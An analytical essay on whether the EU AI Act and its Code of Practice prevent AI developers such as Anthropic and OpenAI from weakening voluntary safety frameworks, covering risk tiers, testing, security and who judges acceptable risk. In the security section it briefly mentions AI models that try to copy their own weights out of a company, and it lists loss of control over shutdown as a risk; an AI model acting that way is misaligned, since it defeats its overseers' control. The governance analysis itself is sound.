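Anthropic's clearest statement about competition concerned California's Senate Bill 53. Without that law, Anthropic (2025) wrote, competition could give companies more and more reason to "dial back" their work on safety and disclosure. This is the core of the argument, but the remedy it describes is mandatory disclosure for competing companies. A company could still dial back its safety programme under such a law, as long as it published the revised programme and followed it.

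Other supporters saw the law as a response to a weakening that had already begun. In June 2025 a group including the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu wrote to the Commission's president that the main providers had "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing". According to CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*, they asked for mandatory third-party testing and more staff for the AI Office. The think tank interface argues in *The GPAI Code of Practice* that the Code matters more than the voluntary Seoul commitments did because it is linked to enforceable legislation.

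Caroli and Uuk (2025) defended the rules on nearly opposite grounds in *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*. To show that companies could comply without delay, they argued that the rules "reflect what many companies already do". This is a good reply to a company that calls the rules impossible, but it also implies that the legal minimum is close to ordinary practice in 2025 and therefore below the practice of the most cautious developers.

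### Ratchets, floors and notice duties

These supporters have different kinds of rule in mind, and the differences are easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a single scale measured how much a framework commits a company to. Larkfield's voluntary policy is at level 7, the legal minimum is 4, and Larkfield wants to cut its policy to 5.

- A **ratchet** forbids moving down from whatever level the company has reached. The cut to 5 breaks it, and so would a cut to 6.
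- A **floor** forbids falling below one fixed level. The cut to 5 respects it, because 5 is above 4.
- A **notice duty** permits any change but requires the company to report it, and perhaps to explain it. Larkfield may cut to 5 if it files a report.

Under a notice duty alone, Larkfield could also cut to 3, which a floor would forbid.

Only a ratchet would prevent everything that counts as weakening, and none of the supporters above claims that the Code is one. Papadatos and Anthropic describe a floor, and Anthropic's argument for the Californian law is mostly about notice.

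A floor also leaves the most cautious companies the most room to weaken their commitments. Larkfield can fall three levels before it reaches the minimum of 4, while a rival already at that level cannot fall at all. Much of the concern about weakening involves companies that had promised more than others. Campos considered Anthropic's policy the best overall in 2025, and Anthropic made the largest single cut in the following year.

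However, a floor can change. If the AI Office raised the minimum from 4 to 6 as safety methods improved, Larkfield's cut to 5 would become unlawful. A floor that rose regularly would work much like a ratchet for the industry as a whole, although a company could still drop any promises that went beyond the minimum. Campos's reading of "state-of-the-art" suggests a rule of this kind.

Weaker voluntary policies could also lead to a lower legal minimum. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky writes that lawmakers find it much easier to require what developers already do than what nobody does yet. He had hoped that voluntary policies would set the minimum for regulation if political support was strong. If he is right about lawmakers, a company that cuts its policy from 7 to 5 may also reduce what they think they can require next time.

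### The premises

The argument that EU law stops the weakening has six premises:

1. **Competition pushes developers to loosen their voluntary policies.** Without some pressure of this kind, there would be little for the law to prevent.
2. **The law requires a framework with definite content.** The Future Society, a non-profit, objected that providers had won "unilateral discretion over the most fundamental aspects of risk management", as quoted in Transformer's *What the EU code of practice actually requires*. (See *What content EU law requires in a framework* and *Who decides what risk is acceptable*.)
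3. **Providers cannot lower that content by revising the document.** The Code tells signatories to update their frameworks "as appropriate", which could favour either side. (See *How a provider may revise its framework*.)
4. **Someone would notice a loosened framework.** Signatories have to keep a changelog, but a company with two documents can change one and leave the other alone. (See *How a provider may revise its framework* and *Separate documents for legal compliance and voluntary policy*.)
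5. **The regulator would act.** Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, told the privacy association IAPP that its credibility now depended on "robust oversight" and "real consequences for non-compliance", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. (See *What the AI Office can do about a weakened framework*.)
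6. **Providers cannot cheaply escape the rules.** Refusing to sign the Code is not an escape in itself, as Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) points out. (See *Whether the EU minimum can be lowered or avoided*.)

If all six were true, they would show that providers cannot go below what the law requires, but companies could still revise any promises that went further. The stronger conclusion, that EU law stops voluntary frameworks from weakening in general, would also require showing that the law demands nearly everything the best frameworks contained, or that it binds each company to its own past promises.

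### How competition could loosen a policy

Larkfield has one rival, Osterby, and each company can choose a strict or a loose policy. Each company's score covers everything it cares about, from revenue to its share of the harm if something goes wrong. If both are strict, each gets 6. If both are loose, neither gains on the other and both run more risk, so each gets 4. If only one is loose, the loose company releases its models sooner and gets 8, while the strict one loses customers and gets 2.

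| | Osterby is strict | Osterby is loose |
|---|---|---|
| **Larkfield is strict** | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| **Larkfield is loose** | 8, 2 | 4, 4 |

Larkfield gains 2 by being loose whatever Osterby does. It gets 8 instead of 6 if Osterby is strict, and 4 instead of 2 if Osterby is loose. Osterby faces the same payoffs, so both loosen and get 4 each, although both would prefer the 6 they would each get if both were strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

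An expected penalty of more than 2 for loose policies changes the outcome. Suppose it is 3. If Osterby is strict, Larkfield gets 6 by being strict and 5 by being loose. If Osterby is loose, Larkfield gets 2 by being strict and 1 by being loose. Strictness is the better choice in both cases, so Larkfield doesn't need to trust Osterby or know what it is doing, which is the main advantage of a law over a mutual promise.

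The expected cost depends on the chance of a penalty as well as its size. If there is a one in two chance that anyone notices the change, and then a one in two chance that the regulator acts, the penalty has to be more than 8. Papadatos doubted in AI Frontiers that the Act's fines would be enough, because many leading developers already spend far more than they earn and might treat a fine as one more expense.

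Larkfield must also have no way to avoid the rules at a small loss. If it could avoid them and lose only 1, perhaps by keeping one product out of the EU, even an enormous fine would not make it strict. The rules must bind its rival, Osterby, too. If they bind only Larkfield, it stays strict while Osterby loosens, and it gets 2, less than the 4 it would get without any law. A company in that position has good reason to lobby against the law, or for extending it to Osterby.

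The penalty does not deter cuts that stay above the legal minimum. If "strict" means level 7 and "loose" means level 5, with the minimum still at 4, neither policy breaks the law, so the expected penalty is zero and both companies loosen as they did before. The law would change their behaviour only if they wanted to go below 4.

### Whether the game fits the industry

The collective action problem that Anthropic gave as its main reason for version 3.0 resembles this game. An Anthropic executive told *TIME* that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports this remark and adds that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulators. The clauses about competitors in all three original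 frameworks also fit this account.

These statements come from interested parties. A company that loosens a promise has reason to blame its rivals, because that sounds better than saying that the promise was hard to keep. That difficulty alone could explain some of the revisions. If Campos is right about the ASL-3 change, Anthropic narrowed the standard because its protections against insiders weren't ready, and it might have done so even without rivals, although competition presumably made it less willing to delay the release.

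Competition can also strengthen voluntary frameworks. When Anthropic explained version 3.0, it said it had hoped for a "race to the top", and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first one. Google DeepMind mostly tightened its framework in 2025, when competition was no less intense. Developers may compete to look responsible while a promise demands little of them, then compete to release quickly once it starts to delay them. This would fit the timing of Anthropic's revisions, though a handful of cases cannot establish it.

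Karnofsky rejects the model more directly. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he writes that today's situation does not fit the prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the frontier would see a rival's pause "as an opportunity rather than a warning". That reason alone is not enough to reject the model, because Osterby also sees Larkfield's strictness as an opportunity in the game above, which is why it loosens. The model does fail if Osterby does not want both companies to be strict, perhaps because it is behind and needs to catch up.

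Suppose Osterby gets only 3 when both companies are strict, with its other results unchanged. It now prefers the race, which gives it 4, so no voluntary agreement would attract it. A law could still work, but the expected penalty would have to be above 5, because Osterby gains 5 by loosening against a strict Larkfield. A penalty of 3, which was enough for Larkfield, would not stop Osterby from loosening. Karnofsky's point is therefore a strong argument against relying on mutual restraint, but a weaker one against binding rules. It suggests that the penalties have to deter the company that most wants to race, which also has the most reason to avoid the EU's rules.

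The first premise seems sound if it means that competition puts real pressure on voluntary policies. Claiming that competition explains every revision would be too strong. The case for a legal minimum does not depend on the stronger claim, because a penalty deters companies that want to save money as well as those that fear their rivals.

### Loosening that corrects a bad rule

Stopping companies from loosening their frameworks may not always be desirable. Karnofsky says version 3.0 was "first and foremost" about learning from design flaws, while the policy itself puts the collective action problem first. He thinks people who want companies to bind themselves as tightly as possible underestimate how often a commitment about the future turns out to be a mistake. Staff then spend their time on an unhelpful rule, or satisfy its wording and forget its purpose.

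Karnofsky gives the example of security, where Anthropic's old policy led it to concentrate on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how much data could leave its systems at once. He considers those limits a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many small, unglamorous improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. A rule that forbade any reduction in the original commitment would have kept the company concentrating on model weights.

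He also gives a reason to think a ratchet would discourage ambitious promises. He writes that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" design if he had expected people to treat the first policy as permanent. In terms of the earlier example, a company that knows it can never go back may start at 5 instead of trying 7 and later settling on 6. Williams and Freund likewise think the industry should not settle on one approach too early.

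Readers who replied to Karnofsky accepted that policies have to change, but not that this justified what Anthropic had done. One reply to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that a company has not committed to pausing under a condition if it can change the commitment at any time. Another said people had expected Anthropic to adjust safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the promise to pause altogether. Karnofsky answered that he had always expected fundamental changes in such a new kind of policy. Other Anthropic staff seem to have given a different impression, since one critic recalled more than a dozen occasions when employees had described the policy as binding.

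The critics' better point is that under a voluntary policy, the company judges its own reasons for changing the policy, and it may have billions of dollars at stake. Karnofsky wants it to be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", but the company decides which reasons are bad. An outside judge could make that decision instead, and could still allow reductions made for good reasons. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic itself recommends that third parties eventually decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, and says this could take the form of national regulation.

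The objection therefore counts heavily against a ratchet, which would block sensible corrections as well as bad ones. It applies to a floor only where the minimum itself is wrong, and regular reviews of the kind the Code's drafters requested could fix that. It barely applies to a notice duty, which lets a company make any correction it is willing to explain. A regulator that could also reject poor explanations would come closest to what Karnofsky and his critics both say they want, but it would need enough expertise to tell a correction from an excuse. Some changes, such as Anthropic's longer gap between evaluations, may be partly both.

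## What content EU law requires in a framework

Article 55 of the AI Act does not mention a framework, so the argument's second premise, that the law requires a framework with definite content, is false of the Act alone. The Code does require a framework. It specifies which risks a company must cover, how well it must test for them and which attackers its security must stop, but it lets the company set the thresholds and choose most of the safeguards.

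### The duties in Article 55

Article 55(1), which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, sets a standard for each of its four duties. Providers must evaluate their models with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", report serious incidents "without undue delay", and ensure "adequate" cybersecurity. They must also assess and mitigate "possible" systemic risks, including their sources, from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it.

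These standards would prevent some weakening even if the Code did not exist. If Larkfield stopped testing for biological weapons, it would struggle to show that it had assessed a possible systemic risk, regardless of its framework. But Article 55 does not settle whether Larkfield's threshold should be "twice as well" or "three times as well", since the company could assess the same risk with either. It also does not require a company to decide in advance which test results would be too dangerous, so Larkfield could look at each new model's results first and then explain why they were acceptable.

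The drafters of the Code derived the framework from these duties. Samwald and colleagues cite Article 55(1), Article 56(5) and three of the Act's recitals (explanatory passages that precede the binding text) as the legal basis for the commitment to adopt one. A framework is therefore only one way to fulfil the Act's duties.

### Four risks that every signatory must cover

Signatories have to assess four "specified" risks for every model with systemic risk:

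- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons much easier to develop.
- **Loss of control:** humans can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

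Companies must also look for other systemic risks, drawing on a long list of examples, from major accidents to the concentration of power. A company must include the four specified risks, but it judges which of the others its model poses, so the rest of its list can shrink from one version to the next.

Here the Code goes beyond some voluntary policies. In February 2026, Anthropic removed nuclear and radiological risks and the reference to cyber operations from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, which never had a threshold for manipulation. As a signatory to the Code, Anthropic still has to assess these risks, and according to its page on voluntary commitments, it assesses all four specified risks under its compliance framework.

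Two frameworks suggest that a signatory could still stop measuring part of a specified risk without removing the category. The Code puts chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons in one category and does not state whether each kind needs its own tiers. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the compliance framework it published in May 2026, the upper CBRN tiers name only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and says it will keep researching the threat. METR's example framework leaves radiological weapons out of its tier because they would probably kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons because an AI model cannot supply the material. These may be sensible reasons for both omissions.

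### Tiers and the safeguards for each

For each of the four risks, signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, and at least one tier must lie beyond the model's current abilities. For other systemic risks, a company may use a different kind of acceptance criterion if tiers are unsuitable, but Samwald and colleagues expressly deny that option for the four. The framework must also describe the safeguards the company would need at each tier, though only at a "high level".

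The Code does not define "measurable". In METR's example, a model reaches a cyber tier when it can solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. OpenAI's middle tier for biological and chemical weapons is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, the same phrase as in its voluntary policy. Tests could settle whether a model has reached METR's tier, but they can only inform a judgment about whether it has reached OpenAI's. In their statement on the Future of Life Institute's page, the drafters asked the AI Office for continuing guidance on how to comply, which could clarify what "measurable" means.

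Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) summarises the requirement as "clear and measurable thresholds for acceptable systemic risk". This sounds stricter than the final text, which requires a company's tiers to be measurable but has the company describe and justify in its own words how it concludes from a tier that a risk is acceptable.

Either version of Larkfield's threshold would satisfy the Code, because "twice as well" and "three times as well" both describe a capability that the same 40 volunteers could measure. METR makes the general point in a note telling developers that the Code does not prescribe the tiers and safeguards in its example and that they should "feel free to adopt alternative commitments".

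A signatory's compliance framework must include the next measurable tier and its planned safeguards before a model reaches that tier. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the evaluations for each safety level before it had models close to that level. A signatory cannot drop the equivalent part of its compliance framework.

OpenAI's compliance framework has three tiers for cyber offence, and one of its models may already have reached the highest. That tier applies to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. The wording is almost identical to the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's voluntary policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold, so Astra has presumably reached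 the top tier of the compliance framework too. The May version of that framework would then need a fourth tier to satisfy the Code for Astra, and OpenAI would decide how far above the third to set it.

The Code leaves the choice of safeguards mostly to signatories. The safeguards must be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, and robust enough against people who try to defeat them. The Code lists filters on a model's inputs and outputs, staged access for vetted users and training a model to refuse certain requests, but only as examples. Larkfield could delete its rule that hired testers get two weeks to attack the filter, but it would still have to test the filter under attack with state-of-the-art methods. The more its case for release depends on the filter working, the more thorough that testing must be.

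### Forecasts and responsibilities

In its framework, the company must estimate when it will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of its models has reached. The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the company must explain its assumptions. These forecasts could help guard against weakening, because several voluntary commitments changed shortly before they would have taken effect, and a forecast would show the AI Office roughly when the next ones were due to take effect. OpenAI's public text contains no such estimates, though the full version sent to the AI Office may.

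A framework must also show who oversees the company's management of systemic risk, who owns the risks, who monitors how the owners handle them, and who assures the board that the whole arrangement works. Samwald and colleagues describe one structure that counts as sufficient. A board committee has oversight, the executives in charge of research and products own the risks, an executive with no responsibility for research or products does the monitoring, and an internal audit function provides the assurance. A company may use a different structure if it can show that the structure suits it.

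The remaining required contents are mostly procedural. The company must explain when it will run lighter tests during development, whether governments or other outsiders influence its release decisions, and how it will update the framework. It must approve the framework at least two weeks before it places a model with systemic risk on the market, and within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model.

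### Standards for testing

The Code is stricter about how companies test than about where they set their tiers. Evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, beyond best practice. Results must be accurate within the test, informative about the world outside it, and reproducible. Testers need relevant expertise, enough computing power, and access to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. They also need enough time, and the Code describes 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods.

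The company still chooses the tests. Larkfield's trial with 40 volunteers is a "human uplift study", one of the methods the Code lists as examples. Larkfield could replace it with written questions, which are also on the list and much cheaper. It would then have to defend the questions as state of the art and suitable for the risk, which would be difficult if competitors still ran trials with people.

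OpenAI's April 2025 revision shows how the testing standard might apply to a real case of weakening. OpenAI had promised to test versions of its models that were given extra training to bring out dangerous abilities, but the revision limited this to models whose weights it planned to release. Under the Code, signatories must match the skill of potential misusers at drawing out a model's abilities, and the Code mentions extra training as one technique. OpenAI can argue that such training is unnecessary if its scenario is a user who can only send requests to the model, but this argument fails if the scenario is a thief who has copied the weights and can train the model further. OpenAI writes the scenarios itself, but they have to be "appropriate" for each risk, and the security part of the Code assumes that theft is a danger.

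The Code also requires signatories to assess systemic risks in full before they place a model on the market, and normally to send the AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its full evaluations from three months to six, which is about the longest these rules would normally allow. A company does not have to update the report if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. OpenAI's compliance framework states the duty a little more loosely. It commits the company to "determine whether to update" the report every six months, and makes an exception if the model has not "materially" changed, a qualification the Code does not contain at that point.

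#### Outside evaluators

Signatories must test each specified risk themselves and also have independent outsiders evaluate it. The Code allows two exceptions (Samwald et al.). One is for a "similarly safe or safer" model, which must raise no materially different risks and score no higher than a reference model on relevant benchmarks, except for minor gains that do not materially increase the risk. The reference model must either have gone through the full process or have been on the market already when the Code appeared in July 2025. This exception will be useful for small and cheap models, but a company could hardly use it for a new frontier model.

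The other exception applies if the company searches for qualified evaluators and finds none. It must have started the search early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and it must treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If Larkfield tried to make the search fail by offering poor terms, the AI Office would have grounds to object, because evaluators are entitled to adequate access, information and time.

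After releasing a model, a signatory must also give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against them for publishing their findings, provided they follow certain rules, and it normally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days.

OpenAI writes in its compliance framework only that it "may" seek input from outside experts, which may include independent evaluators. This is close to its voluntary policy, under which it works with third parties on capability tests if it decides a release needs deeper testing and suitable testers are available. The Code makes outside evaluation the default and requires the company to justify going without it. OpenAI signed the Code, so it is bound by this duty despite the softer wording, but a reader of the public framework would not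 learn that the duty exists.

### The security minimum

The Code's most exact figures concern theft. Each signatory writes a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its protections are meant to stop. They must include non-state outside attackers, insiders, and any other attackers the company should expect, given what its models can do now or will soon be able to do.

The glossary defines the outside attacker as a group roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, spending several months and up to EUR 1 million on the operation. The group already has major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no existing access to the company. Every signatory has to assume at least this opponent in its framework, so Larkfield could not lower its goal to stopping amateurs, whatever its competitors did.

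The Code defines insiders broadly but without figures, including senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who get themselves hired, and AI models that try to copy their own weights out of the company. It covers skilled insiders, whom Anthropic excluded when it rewrote its ASL-3 footnote in May 2025. Campos was therefore probably right that the Code's security goal is wider than Anthropic's revised standard. However, the measures the Code lists against insiders are fairly modest, mainly background checks, staff training, periodic integrity tests, isolated environments for running models, and checks for tampering with training data. A company could do all of this and still lose its weights to a talented engineer, and the Code does not specify what level of insider skill a company must be able to withstand.

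The Code does not name state attackers. The AI Office could argue that a company with one of the world's most capable models should expect them. However, METR's example framework aims for level 3 on RAND's scale, which it describes as protection against "most malicious attackers". When Anthropic turned its commitment to level 4 into a recommendation, it gave up something the Code does not clearly require.

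Companies have more freedom over methods. Samwald and colleagues pair each security objective with particular measures. For example, a company should use encryption with at least 256-bit security to keep anyone from reading the model weights in storage or transit. It may substitute another measure that achieves the same objective, but it must explain the change in its report to the AI Office. This is close to the rule that critics of rigid policies want, because a company can replace an ineffective measure while maintaining the same protection. It may also phase in the measures as its models become more capable.

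The Code exempts a model from the whole security commitment if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing the weaker model. As freely available models improve, the exemption will cover more of a company's older models without any revision of the framework, though Article 55 will still require "adequate" cybersecurity for them.

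### What is fixed and what is open

The table sets the Code's requirements beside the choices that remain with the company.

| Subject | What the Code fixes | What the provider fills in |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Four risks always, plus a search for others | Which other risks count, and how finely to divide the four |
| Risk tiers | Based on capabilities, measurable, at least one not yet reached | How many tiers there are and where each begins |
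| Safeguards | A description for each tier, and robustness against attack | Which safeguards to use |
| Forecasts | An estimate of when the next tier will be reached, with reasons | The method and the dates |
| Responsibilities | Oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance | Who holds each role |
| Evaluations | State-of-the-art methods, before release and then usually every six months for the most capable models | The scenarios and the tests |
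| Outside evaluators | Required, with two exceptions | Whom to appoint, among qualified candidates |
| Security | A minimum set of attackers and a list of objectives | Further attackers, alternative measures and the timing |

The premise is partly true for signatories. The Code protects well against companies removing a risk category, somewhat against their lowering testing and security standards, and much less against their raising a threshold. A company that raised one of its tiers would still have a tier of the required kind, so the AI Office would have to argue that the new tier was inappropriate or poorly justified.

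These content rules do not protect commitments that go beyond the Code's list. Anthropic's old promise not to train or release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards is a harder case, because the Code also has a rule about when signatories may proceed, and the effect of that rule depends on who decides what risk is acceptable.

### The case of harmful manipulation

If the Code is strongest against the removal of a risk category, OpenAI's removal of persuasion should be a favourable case for it. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (2023) tracked persuasion on a scale from "low" to "critical". When OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, its recent models had reached "medium", according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). That was one step below the level at which OpenAI could not have released them.

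OpenAI's reason was that persuasion did not fit its new criteria, which it had written itself. A tracked risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools made possible, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" meant thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An influence campaign can do great harm to an election without killing anyone, so it is easy to see why persuasion did not qualify. OpenAI added that many of the problems with AI persuasion needed society-wide solutions.

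The Code appeared three months later and included harmful manipulation as one of its four specified risks. OpenAI signed the Code, so its May 2026 compliance framework lists harmful manipulation, with influence operations and election interference as examples. The framework includes a heading for harmful manipulation risk tiers but lists no tiers under it. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" because the field is so new, and says that monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing before release.

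Taken at face value, this falls short of the Code in three ways. Signatories must define measurable tiers for each specified risk, but OpenAI defines none for manipulation. They must evaluate the model for each risk, but OpenAI is "still in the early stages of developing an approach" to assessing manipulation. They must also estimate the probability and severity of the harm, which OpenAI says it currently does only for the other three risks.

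The full text of OpenAI's framework, which the AI Office receives, could contain tiers for manipulation, but this seems unlikely. OpenAI calls the public document a "publicly available summary" of its framework for the purposes of the Code, and Samwald and colleagues let companies omit sensitive material from such summaries. However, the summary gives detailed tiers for the other three risks, including some for loss of control that OpenAI also calls exploratory. A company with finished tiers for manipulation would also have little reason to describe its work as being at an early stage.

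OpenAI could also defend its approach on the merits. Influence campaigns involve many accounts and real audiences, so a company may learn more by watching for them than by questioning a model before release. The drafters accept in general terms that other methods can be as safe or safer. But the Code requires monitoring as well as evaluations, and it lets a company replace tiers with other criteria only for risks outside the four. OpenAI's argument would be a good reason to amend the Code but a weak reason to think that the company's published text already complies.

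Google DeepMind's experience suggests that the requirement is feasible. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) defines a capability level for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes settings, where this could reasonably result in severe harm. Google DeepMind (2026) calls this level exploratory, but the company has a method for measuring manipulation, in which researchers record people's attitudes, randomly assign them to a condition with or without AI, and then record their attitudes and behaviour again. A company can therefore set a provisional tier while admitting that the science is young. METR reads the Code the same way, and the manipulation section of its example framework opens with a note that developers should define a measurable tier.

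The gap may have a simpler explanation. OpenAI (2026) published the compliance framework on 28 May, two months before the Commission could enforce anything, so an incomplete section was tolerable then. The Commission has had enforcement powers since August, and the AI Office's response to the section will show whether it insists on tiers that the Code plainly requires.

The law has so far had a limited effect in this example. OpenAI removed persuasion from a document it controlled, and the Code restored the subject in another document, which OpenAI has to show to a regulator. The Code did not restore the old rule that a "high" rating for persuasion blocked a release. The compliance framework has a general rule against deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but without tiers, nobody outside the company can tell what level of manipulation would be unacceptable.

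### How much of this companies already did

The closer a legal minimum is to what companies had already promised, the more weakening it prevents. In *Existing Industry Practice for the EU AI Act's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice Safety and Security Measures* (2025), Stelling and colleagues searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies, mainly safety frameworks and the reports that accompany new models, for passages relevant to the safety and security measures in the Code's third draft (March 2025). For most of the measures, they found passages from at least five companies.

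This supports Caroli and Uuk's claim that the rules reflect what many companies were already doing, but it does not show that the companies would have complied. Stelling and colleagues looked for precedents and did not judge compliance, so a vague sentence about outside testing could count as a precedent for a detailed duty to arrange it. If only five of more than a dozen companies had a precedent for a given measure, many of the others may have written nothing on it. The final Code also differs from the third draft, so the result does not apply to it exactly.

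If most of the Code had precedents, its main contribution was to make promises that some companies had already made, and could withdraw, harder for every signatory to withdraw. This is useful in a minimum standard, and it works best for promises that several companies shared, such as testing for cyber risks, and worst for those that only one company had made.

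## Who decides what risk is acceptable

The Code lets each company decide where to set its risk tiers. A signatory might therefore be able to lower its standard by changing what it counts as an acceptable risk, while keeping everything the Code requires in its framework. Measure 4.1 covers how a company judges whether a risk is acceptable, and Measure 4.2 covers what it may do afterwards.

### The rule for proceeding

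Under Measure 4.1, the company writes its own acceptance criteria, which it uses to decide whether a risk is acceptable. For the four specified risks, these criteria are mainly the risk tiers. The company must also justify the criteria by explaining how their use "ensures" that each risk, and the model's overall systemic risk, is acceptable.

When the company applies the criteria to a model, it must leave a safety margin in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, the tests missed some of its abilities, or users get round the safeguards. The Code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but gives no figure. Anthropic's sixfold buffer, which it replaced with informal estimates in 2024, was a margin of this kind. A signatory could not drop its margin altogether, but it could perhaps defend an informal estimate if nobody had a better method.

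Measure 4.2 lets a signatory proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, or soon will not be, the signatory must add safeguards to reduce them and repeat the assessment before it continues. If necessary, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model.

Measure 4.2 is close to the pause commitment that Anthropic removed from its voluntary policy in February 2026. Both cover development as well as release, but Measure 4.2 is stricter in one way, because it makes no exception for what competitors do. As a signatory of the Code, Anthropic is still committed not to proceed with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. But Anthropic itself decides whether the risks are acceptable, and the Code does not define "acceptable".

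The missing definition matters for companies that weigh a model's benefits against its risks, as Anthropic does in its Risk Reports. Measure 4.1 requires a company to consider "at least" what it has learned about the risks, which arguably lets it consider benefits too. A company could then call a dangerous model's risk acceptable because of the model's benefits, and Measure 4.2 would not stop the release.

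### Why acceptability is hard to check

Other safety-critical industries usually judge a risk by multiplying the severity of a harm by its likelihood, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. To get from Larkfield's "twice as well" to an amount of harm, someone would have to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, how many of them would fail without the model, and how much damage the rest would do. The Code requires signatories to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but it accepts a single word such as "moderate" as an estimate.

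The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, a review by independent experts, found in its November update that the field lacks clear methods for defining acceptable levels of risk or linking capabilities to them. The AI Office therefore has no established figure to compare with a company's own.

How much danger the public should bear is partly a political choice, so better science alone cannot settle it. In *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion*, Palumbo argues that the AI Act delegates political discretion by having private companies assess and mitigate systemic risks under the Commission's sole supervision. Palumbo tests this against the Meroni doctrine, case law limiting the discretionary powers that EU institutions can hand to other bodies. If the objection is sound, the Commission has reason to examine companies' criteria for acceptable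 risk closely, though the legislature may also have reason to set the limits itself.

### How the Code defines its standards

Much in these measures depends on the word "appropriate", which applies to the tiers, the safety margin and the safeguards. Samwald and colleagues define it so that a company can meet it through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The definition includes nothing below best practice, so that seems to be the minimum.

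Best practice means the methods "accepted amongst providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" as the best at a given time. The state of the art is a higher standard, the forefront of research. The Code applies it to the framework as a whole, model evaluations, and the modelling and estimation of risks. Under one of the Code's recitals, appropriate measures will often have to be state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

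Under these definitions, one company's improvement can raise the standard for every signatory. Suppose Osterby, Larkfield's rival, publishes a way of using AI agents to attack filters, and the agents find flaws in two days that hired testers miss in two weeks. The method is now at the forefront of research, so it counts as state of the art. Signatories must test their safeguards with state-of-the-art techniques, so Larkfield has to adopt the method or find one as good, even though its own framework hasn't changed. If providers come to accept the method as the best available, it also becomes best practice. Larkfield may also have to reassess models it has already released, because a major improvement in evaluation methods can be a reason to update their reports. This would be the rising minimum that Campos hoped for, but it depends on Osterby publishing its method.

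The standard could also fall. If Larkfield, Osterby and the other providers all came to think that two days of testing by people was enough, that would become best practice, since the definition refers only to what providers accept at the time. The drafters had only a handful of providers in mind, so a few companies could change what the group accepts. They could do this without conspiring, by copying each other's revisions, as Williams and Freund feared companies would copy Anthropic's.

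Two features of the definitions limit such a fall. The state of the art includes research outside the companies, and a method that a university or government institute has shown to work does not become worse because companies stop using it. Best practice also depends on what providers accept as best, which can differ from what they do. Anthropic, for example, recommends security against state-level theft to the whole industry without promising it. The AI Office could cite that recommendation as evidence of what providers consider best, especially if other companies made similar ones. (Companies might then become more reluctant to publish recommendations they do not follow.)

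Neither feature does much to determine where a tier should be set. Researchers can show that one test finds more of the dangerous abilities than another, but they cannot show in the same way that "twice as well" is the right limit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that frameworks differ in how they define tiers and thresholds, how often they require evaluations, and how large a buffer they leave before a threshold. If providers have no shared view of where a tier belongs, the AI Office will struggle to argue that one company's tier is below best practice.

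### Interpreting the Code by its purpose

The Code's recitals weigh against a company that follows its wording but defeats its aim. Signatories recognise that every measure "shall be interpreted in light of the objective to assess and mitigate systemic risks", and that the precautionary principle is important where scientific data do not allow a complete assessment. A company would therefore struggle to defend a higher tier by arguing that nobody has proved the lower one necessary.

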